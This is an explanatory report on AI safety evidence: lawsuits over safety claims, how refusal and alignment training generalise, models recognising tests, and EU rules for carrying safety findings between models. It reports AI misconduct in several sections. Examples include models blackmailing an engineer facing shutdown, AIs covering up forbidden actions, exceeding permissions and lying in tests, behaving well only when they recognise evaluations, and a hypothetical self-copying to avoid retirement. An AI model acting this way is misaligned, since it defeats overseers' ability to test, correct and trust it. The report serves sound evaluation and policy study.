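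This application to new settings follows from the general rule, but the Evolv case did not test it. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, one count concerned false and unsupported performance claims, and the other concerned the supposedly independent report. Neither depended on the difference between stadiums and schools. Because the company settled, no judge had to decide how much evidence its claims required. Substantiation law also mostly works after the sale, when a school may already have spent years under a contract, whereas some newer AI laws also require audits.

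### The 2026 cases against AI developers

The FTC is now applying the same law to claims about general-purpose AI. It began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation at the end of September. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, says the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts but that neither report described specific conduct. In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

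Investigators in a substantiation case have to compare what a company told the public with what it knew at the time, so it makes sense for them to request both safety records and marketing materials. The request doesn't show that they have found a discrepancy. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

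Attorneys general in at least eight states, including Arizona, Idaho and Iowa, have sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. A separate suit that California filed in November also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

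In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The states also cite an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company. OpenAI says it is reviewing its models for similar behaviour and has found nothing close to that incident. The states have yet to prove their allegations in court.

These claims will be harder to judge than Evolv's. Anyone can carry a knife through a scanner and see whether the alarm sounds, but "adequate safety testing" could describe either the work OpenAI did or the safety users can expect. If the phrase describes only the work, OpenAI might defend it by producing its test records. If parents reasonably understood it to mean that the product was safe for their children, the company would need evidence about the long, emotional conversations that some children have with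 chatbots, not just good scores on single questions from adults.

OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all of the incidents in the states' October suits may predate it. Harm from the earlier product can show that past claims were deceptive, but it is weaker evidence about the version teenagers use now. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. The most direct evidence so far comes from Common Sense Media, a watchdog group that examined the teenage version and said in October that some of its protections don't work as intended.

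## Do AI safety techniques hold outside the settings where they were tested?

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* uses the term situation-generalisation for the assumption that a chatbot will behave in other situations much as it did in tests. Any lab that says it has tested a chatbot adequately relies on this assumption, since nobody can test every conversation that users might start. But researchers can check how far it holds by training or testing a safety measure in one setting and measuring it in another. Experiments published in 2026 did this for several changes of setting that are common in AI products. Many techniques carried over in part, but it was often hard to predict which parts would.

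### From English to other languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly in English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. To test how English training affects other languages, they started with a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) that other people had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They trained each model to prefer the refusal in pairs of answers to harmful requests. Then they gave it 1,400 new harmful requests in each of 12 European languages and counted the unsafe answers. The table shows the results for English and the average for six languages with less text to learn from: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

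| Refusal training | Large model, English | Large model, six languages | Small model, English | Small model, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% | 75% | 59% |
| English only | under 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| All 12 languages | 0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| All except English | 2.4% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

Most of the effect of English training carried over to other languages. But the large model would have looked almost perfect in an English test, while it still gave unsafe answers to 20% of the requests in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages nearly closed the gap, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so quantity may explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because training on six times as many examples in six widely spoken languages still left 5.2% of answers in the other six unsafe.

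In the small model, by contrast, English-only training gave the better result. However, it also made the model much less likely to reply in the user's language, which serves users poorly even when the reply is safe. For German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40%.

Transfer between two languages can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The small model gave 6% unsafe answers in Latvian after training only in English, but 35% in English after training only in Latvian.

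Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested models as their developers had released them. They took 200 harmful requests from an English benchmark, produced versions in 60 languages and had another AI model judge the answers. Olmo 3.1, an open model, gave no unsafe answers to the English originals but answered 13.7% of the translated requests unsafely. The gap is too large to be chance, since finding no unsafe answers in 200 puts the English rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Some of the gap may be due to wording, because the translated versions also replaced some of the original phrases. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, and Qwen 3.5's stayed below 1% in both. Someone using English scores to choose between Olmo and Llama for a multilingual service would have picked Olmo, although Llama answered fewer of the translated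 requests unsafely.

Further training on data of this kind cut unsafe answers from 21.5% to 2.9% in a smaller Olmo model and from 15.9% to 2.0% in a small Llama model. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that the models improved almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those included, which is good evidence that they had learned more than a list of phrases.

The side effects carried over less predictably. After the training, Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 2.7%. Llama's refusals of such requests hardly changed, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 84% to 68.5%. The refusal figures may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked a request as harmless. Even so, a developer who borrows a safety technique should check how else it changes the model.

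### From answering questions to taking actions

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. Many safety tests leave out the scaffold. They describe a situation to the model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that the answers are unlikely to show how an agent built on the same model will behave.

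One paper gives the example of asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid retirement. The question states that the retirement is tomorrow, that the model has the access it needs, and that copying itself is an option. A real agent at the same company might instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy and gossip about rival labs, with the news of its replacement buried in a cheerful email. It would have to notice the news, work out what it meant and think of copying itself. It could also choose among many actions, each of which would change what it saw next. A model that answers "no" to the question has therefore faced a much simpler situation than the agent would. The argument is mostly theoretical, and the paper accepts that experiments will have to settle the matter.

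OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, provides some evidence. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on as many documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety.

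On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the copy trained on good examples chose the better action most often and the copy trained on bad examples least often, as expected. In most of the conversation tests, these two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests with tools, including programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. Based on the multiple-choice results alone, training on good examples would have appeared to work.

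### Teaching Claude why

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that place a model in a fictional company as an agent and give it a reason to misbehave. In one test, the agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. This was enough while people mainly used Claude to chat, but not for agents.

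Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the model always declined to misbehave. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated examples in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons for declining, which worked much better.

The other approach was to train the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule or avoid oversight to achieve a reasonable goal. The model has no tools and nothing at stake, and only has to give thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

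| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, correct behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on advice therefore matched the best result from training on test-like cases, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also generalised better. On a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

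Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train a model on cases that resemble the test, because this improves the score that would have revealed a problem without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained this way. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

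The success of training on advice depended heavily on Claude rewriting each draft answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. So changing the subject from the model's own dilemmas to users' dilemmas achieved little by itself. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of the subject from the effect of answer quality, because the researchers improved the two sets of examples in different ways.

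Two other methods helped as well:

- The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not written to resemble the tests. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later training.
- They added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent tests improved faster.

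Among models with different amounts of training on the constitution, those that gave better answers to open questions about values also tended to do better on the blackmail test. This suggests that answers to such questions can help predict behavior. But the extra training probably improved both, so the answers might be a poor guide to a model trained differently. Scores also depended on whether researchers asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think.

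Seven months later, Anthropic published a much less optimistic assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AIs had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

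The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training generalise better than others, but they tested only three kinds of misconduct and one broader audit, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. A customer could reasonably prefer a model trained on reasons because of these results, but the results don't show that the model will behave well as an agent in the customer's own systems.

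### From one kind of harm to another

If a filter stops requests for help with weapons, the company that made it might claim that it will also stop requests for help with fraud, even if it tested the filter mainly on weapons. Such a claim usually has little direct support, because experiments that train a filter on one kind of harm and test it on another seem to be much scarcer than similar experiments across languages.

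AI safety techniques may not hold outside the settings where they were tested. A filter that learned to recognise weapons requests mostly by their vocabulary could miss a request for help with a false invoice, which may contain only ordinary business words. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that safety benchmarks define harm in different ways, so a filter could do well on one benchmark's definition of a privacy violation and badly on another's.

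The closest evidence comes from Neuwinger and colleagues, who tested models' own refusals rather than separate filters. They replaced parts of translated requests with local references, such as an extremist group known mainly in one country. The kind of harm stayed the same, but recognising it required local knowledge. Most models gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the localised requests than to the plain translations, but the two versions often exposed different weaknesses. When the rest of the wording was identical, fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that got through in at least one version got through in both. A filter could likewise keep its average score in a new country but miss harmful content of a kind it had not missed before.

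The way a user presents a request can matter more than its language. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, gave unsafe answers to about 2% of the localised requests, but to about 25% when the researchers put such requests inside text designed to get around safety training.

Researchers could test whether a filter works on unfamiliar harms by leaving one category out of its training. The dataset from Krasnodębska and colleagues sorts its requests into 14 categories, such as privacy, hate and election fraud. A developer could train a filter on 13 of them, test it on the fourteenth and repeat this for each category. With 100 requests per category in each language, the test could expose a filter that fails badly on unfamiliar harms. However, a filter that caught all 100 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

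### From tests to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a lab could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was sensible because the companies did not treat inconclusive tests as evidence of safety.

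Test results can differ from real use even when models don't recognise that they are being tested. Most tests of agents record only whether the agent completed the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which a software project's maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed a coding benchmark. They also point out that an agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting part of the project. A customer would want to know about the deletion but couldn't learn about it from the score.

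Safety results may also fail to carry over when a model can tell it is being tested. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed to have no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but the model had become much better at realising when it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained this model on cases resembling its blackmail test. Such training might teach a model to recognise tests as well as to behave well in them, and researchers can't separate the two effects from the score alone.

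A simple calculation shows how much recognition can weaken a good result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of certain situations but never when it recognises a test. If it can't tell the test scenarios from real use, its chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If it recognises 95% of the scenarios, it will misbehave in only 0.25% of them, and its chance of a clean result becomes

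0.9975^100 ≈ 78%

A model that never misbehaves would always get a clean result, but a model that misbehaves elsewhere could get one too if it recognises the test and behaves well during it. A clean result is therefore strong evidence of safety if such a model would rarely recognise the test, and almost worthless if it usually would. When the model recognises most scenarios, running more of the same kind helps only slowly, and it doesn't help at all if the model recognises every one.

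An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction usually does. When they gave the AI in a related scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved much more often. A high rate of blackmail in such a test may therefore overstate how often the model would blackmail someone at a real company, although a real situation could resemble the story.

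Labs can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but the model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together, one to describe a target model's internal activity in a short text and the other to reconstruct the activity from that text. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, they also checked these findings with other methods.

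This kind of work is becoming more important because models' written reasoning is getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Another option is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that it had made the tests in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic. OpenAI goes further in one of its deception tests by having a model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. This should be harder for the model to distinguish from real use, because everything except its own reply is real. The approach is less suitable for agents, since a lab can't safely replay a session in which the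 agent sends real emails or moves real money.

### What the successful techniques have in common

Some safety techniques have worked in several settings beyond the one where they were developed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to fix ten known problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to attempts to get around safety training. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a model and used the results to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with many exchanges, and on larger models. They did better than methods developed by 28 experienced researchers, who each spent up to eight hours.

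In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, including three for privacy. A method that exploits a quirk of one privacy benchmark is unlikely to help on the other two, which may be why the winning methods carried over. Variety seems to have helped elsewhere too. The large Llama model did best after refusal training in 12 languages, and Claude improved faster as an agent when its safety conversations included descriptions of tools.

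Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped Claude, but it may not be enough. OpenAI's documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, yet their effect disappeared in the tests with tools. OpenAI's models received no safety training afterwards, whereas Anthropic's small model did, and the benefit of its documents lasted. Perhaps the documents work mainly by making later safety training more effective, or perhaps OpenAI's covered too narrow a range of scenarios. Neither company ran the other's procedure, so both explanations remain open.

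AI safety researchers may also have published more of their successes than their failures, as nudge researchers did. *Teaching Claude Why* is about methods that worked surprisingly well, and a reader can't tell how many others Anthropic tried. For this reason, it is useful that OpenAI published a negative result.

Even the successes mostly show that an improvement on one test carried over to another. A held-out benchmark and an automated audit are both better evidence than the benchmark used in training, but a model might recognise either as a test. A lab could measure whether a technique reduces harm in use by introducing it for a random half of its users and comparing how often reviewers find serious misconduct by the model in each group's conversations. Detecting a change in rare harms would require a great many conversations, which large AI companies have.

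## When may a lab carry a safety finding from one model to the next?

AI labs release models in families and update them often. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and at least three more small models between May and August 2026. A lab can rerun automated tests on every model, but some important tests need people who are in short supply. In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists try to get dangerous help from a model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without the model.

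*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks. A lab that released six models a year and tested each for four such risks would need 480 business days, or nearly two years of one team's time. So labs often run the full set of tests on their strongest model and apply the results to related models.

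### What the labs argue

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) contains the simplest version of the argument. Google had tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro and found it did not reach any "critical capability level", Google's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. Flash was less capable than Pro, so Google concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach one either. This reasoning about ability is sound as long as the weaker model is weaker at everything the dangerous task requires.

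Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) both rely on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. These cases were harder than Google's earlier ones because the new models did not score lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on everything.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 76.2% | 78.4% | 74.0% |
| Programming in a terminal | 70.3% | 76.2% | 54.0% |
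| Multi-step work with tools | 78.2% | 83.6% | – |
| Financial analysis | 43.0% | 57.9% | – |
| Difficult academic questions | 44.4% | 40.2% | – |
| Abstract puzzles | 77.1% | 72.1% | – |

Google therefore could not argue that 3.5 Flash was weaker, so it argued that the model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas that matter for severe risks. This may well be right, but readers cannot check it because the model card does not give the supporting scores. Google did run extra tests of 3.5 Flash's hacking ability, because earlier models in the series had come close enough to the critical level to trigger an alert.

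Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 relies partly on findings about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran its full set of tests for help with chemical and biological weapons on Mythos Preview, but only the automated ones on Opus 4.8, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. It had also judged that Mythos Preview could not replace the company's researchers and had not doubled the pace of progress. It reasoned that because Opus 4.8 was less capable, "both conclusions carry over directly".

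Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests, and Anthropic explained why neither result worried it. In the first, Opus 4.8 designed DNA fragments that got past gene-synthesis companies' screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview scored zero. Anthropic thinks the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, nobody knows how well Mythos Preview would have done, and the test provides no evidence that Opus 4.8 is weaker. The mistake matters less than it might because Anthropic already assumes both models could help people make known weapons, and restricts them accordingly.

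In the second test, Opus 4.8 was slightly better at ranking RNA sequences by how well they would work. Anthropic then looked at only the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 did much worse. The new measure is sensible, since a weapons developer would make only the most promising candidates. But a lab that adds a measure after an unwelcome result can pick one that happens to be reassuring, so it would be better to choose the measures in advance.

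Anthropic tested Opus 4.8's conduct directly rather than relying only on findings carried over from earlier models. It also considered new risks from releasing the model to the general public, such as the model undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

A lab can also carry over its precautions. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. If Sonnet 5.5 did not need them, it will have refused some users unnecessarily, but wrongly assuming that an earlier model's safety finding applies to a new one could do far more harm.

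### The EU rule

The EU's rule for relying on an earlier model is in Appendix 2 of the safety chapter of its code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code was published on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

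A lab first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's publication, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the lab must have judged the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the EU.
2. The lab has enough insight into the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a lab's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the lab has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
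3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. After looking for risks, the lab does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The lab may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
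3. The lab knows of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher. The differences to consider include propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do).

The lab makes this comparison separately for each risk. Every lab has to consider at least four risks: loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

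The rule for similarly safe models mainly reduces outside scrutiny. A lab with such a model does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the lab can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. It does not have to publish a summary of the report either. The lab still has to assess the model itself, although it may reuse parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate. It also has to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

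The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about either model, but does not give a number. Suppose both models answer 120 of 200 benchmark questions correctly. The 95% margin of error on the difference is almost ten percentage points, so the new model could still be noticeably better. If the lab treats the two results as independent, the new model would have to score about eight points lower, or 52%, before the lab could be 95% confident that it was no better. With 2,000 questions, a gap of about two and a half points would be enough. Checking only for a statistically significant increase would create a bad incentive, because a shorter benchmark would make the rule easier to pass.

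If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the lab has six months to find another one or to complete everything it had skipped. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash only five months after Gemini 3 Flash, so a lab could replace a model before the deadline. In the meantime, the lab still has to update its report if the case for the new model's safety has weakened materially, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

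The code does not state whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. Its wording suggests not, because a reference model assessed under the code must have gone through the full process, and a model that qualified by comparison may have gone through only part of it. If labs read the rule differently, small increases in ability could add up over several generations, as small changes to medical devices can under the US test of substantial equivalence. Google avoided this by comparing 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite directly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of comparing each with the small model it was based on.

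### A smaller model that can use a computer

Suppose a lab has fully assessed a model called Large, which can only write text. Its new model, Small, scores lower on every benchmark the lab runs, including those for biology, programming and persuasion. But the lab has trained Small to operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing.

The benchmark condition may not stop the lab from relying on Large, because a lab that isn't careful could argue that its usual benchmarks were enough. A careful lab would treat computer use as relevant, test it, and find that Large has no computer-use score to compare.

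The condition about known differences does stop it, at least for cyberattacks. The lab trained Small to use a computer, so it can't claim not to know about the difference, and the code lists computer use among the abilities that can create severe risks. Some invented numbers show how the risk could rise even though Small is less capable in other ways. Large produces a working plan for breaking into a poorly protected system 40% of the time, and one in 20 of the people who ask can carry it out. Small produces a working plan only 25% of the time, but carries it out itself in 60% of those cases. The chance of a successful break-in is

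0.40 × 0.05 = 2% with Large

0.25 × 0.60 = 15% with Small

The condition about new ways of causing harm probably rules out the transfer too, because every attack with Large needed a person with some skill. The lab might still rely on Large for a risk that computer use does not affect, but it would have to argue for that separately. It could also offer a version of Small that can't control a computer. Comparisons under the code are between single versions of models, so this version might qualify, as long as customers could not easily restore the ability with their own software.

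Real small models have improved in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the model as "not a frontier model" but reports large improvements in computer use. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 74.0% on a computer-use test, up from 54.3% for the model it was based on. Google's comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is easier to defend than the invented lab's, because 3.1 Pro was already slightly better at computer use than Flash-Lite when Google assessed it. If Google had compared Flash-Lite with its predecessor instead, it would have failed the benchmark condition.

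### Old models and changes in conduct

A model's release before July 2025 is weak evidence that it is safe. Georgetown University's CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the EU's highest-risk category. All four predate the code, so any of them could serve as a reference without the code's assessment if it met the other two conditions. This has limited practical effect because a new model must score no higher than the old one, and fewer new models will do so each year. But an old model may also have been easier to misuse, and then being no worse is a low standard.

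A more lasting weakness is that benchmarks measure ability better than propensity. Two models with the same score in biology may differ in how readily they help someone make a weapon. The code lets labs define their risk levels by ability alone.

A new model can behave worse in some ways even when it improves in others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of an updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that replaced an earlier one in ChatGPT in August. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI did not see an increase in its experiments with real users, so the simulation may exaggerate the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on most of Anthropic's measures of conduct. In several settings, though, it was easier than its predecessor to mislead with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, a gap that extra safeguards closed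 in practice.

In the clearest case, a lab decided not to release the new model. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model, released in early September 2026, the company's most aligned. One test gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and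 had gone beyond its assigned tasks. GPT-6 Astra's good results a few weeks earlier did not establish how its successor would behave, which OpenAI learned by testing the successor itself.

The EU rule would probably not have let OpenAI apply GPT-6 Astra's results to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI expected the newer model to be much better at working without human help, so it would have failed the benchmark condition. The rule is more likely to miss an update that changes how a model behaves but not what it can do. Then only the condition about known differences could stop the transfer, and a lab that has not tested the new model's behavior may not know of any differences. The code does require labs to evaluate the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", but "and/or" arguably lets them leave propensities out.

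Outside testers caught a change of this kind before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) did not find a distinct jump in the model's biological abilities. But with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all such requests. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might have been protected anyway, but the early variant had largely lost one layer of protection. Ability scores would not have revealed this loss, and a lab that used the exemption would not have needed to invite SecureBio.

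A model's ability to recognise tests can also change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports direct tests of a later small model, which reached the alert threshold for both weapons and cyberattacks but not the critical level for either. The model had better situational awareness than Gemini 3.1 Pro and could tell when it was in a test environment, so an equally good score on a test of conduct would be weaker evidence than it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

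### The case for the rule

Samwald and colleagues argue that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that labs need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Qualified outside evaluators are scarce enough that the code has a second exemption for labs that start looking early and can't find any. Experts who spend a month confirming that a small model lacks abilities a larger one also lacked have a month less to evaluate the larger model's successor. A lab that had to repeat every assessment for each version might also delay small updates, including those that fix safety problems.

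Relying on earlier results can also let a lab focus on the tests that matter most. Anthropic did not fix its faulty DNA-screening test because it already restricted models that might help people make known weapons. Instead, it worked on better tests of whether models could help develop new ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often labs use the EU rule, because labs justify the comparison in their reports to the AI Office and the code waives the public summary for similarly safe models. Google's public cards for its smaller models refer to its own safety framework instead of the code. METR (2025) provides an example safety framework for developers that includes a section on similarly safe models.

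The argument from cost is strongest for tests of ability that require experts. A stronger model's failure at a dangerous task is also good evidence about a weaker model with the same tools. The cost argument is much weaker for tests of conduct and safeguards, many of which are automated. Anthropic divided the work this way for Opus 4.8, and the EU could do the same by limiting the exemption to tests of ability. Outside checks of safeguards need not delay a release for long. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later.

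## Do governance methods from other industries work for AI?

A lab that relies on the EU's rule for similarly safe models has to justify the comparison to a regulator in writing. British nuclear operators have written such safety arguments since the 1960s, and researchers who want AI labs to do the same usually mention this history. Their recommendation is also a transferred safety claim, in this case about a governance method. It needs evidence that the method reduced harm in the industry it came from, and some reason to think AI has the support factors the method depends on.

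### Safety cases in British industry

As Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to a reactor fire at Windscale eight years earlier. Regulators had focused on whether operators followed set rules. They began to set goals instead, and each operator had to argue that its own plant met them. The rationale was that operators knew their plants best and that detailed rules would fall behind the technology. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after disasters in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

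Suppose the operator of an oil platform claims that its crew could escape a gas fire. Its evidence is that the crew reached the lifeboats within 12 minutes in every drill, and that the walls along the escape route withstood an hour of fire in a test. The operator then argues that these results support the claim, for instance because the walls would keep smoke out for much longer than the crew needs. It also states the environment in which the argument holds, such as a crew of up to 150 and the present layout. If it later adds a block of cabins, it has to check the argument again.

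A safety case is a promising tool for judging transferred claims because it states the environment in which its claims apply, which a new user can compare with their own. The Ariane 5 inquiry similarly asked for a declaration of every critical device's limits.

### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, and later summarised its findings for nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He explains that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that dated from design decisions and modifications made decades earlier.

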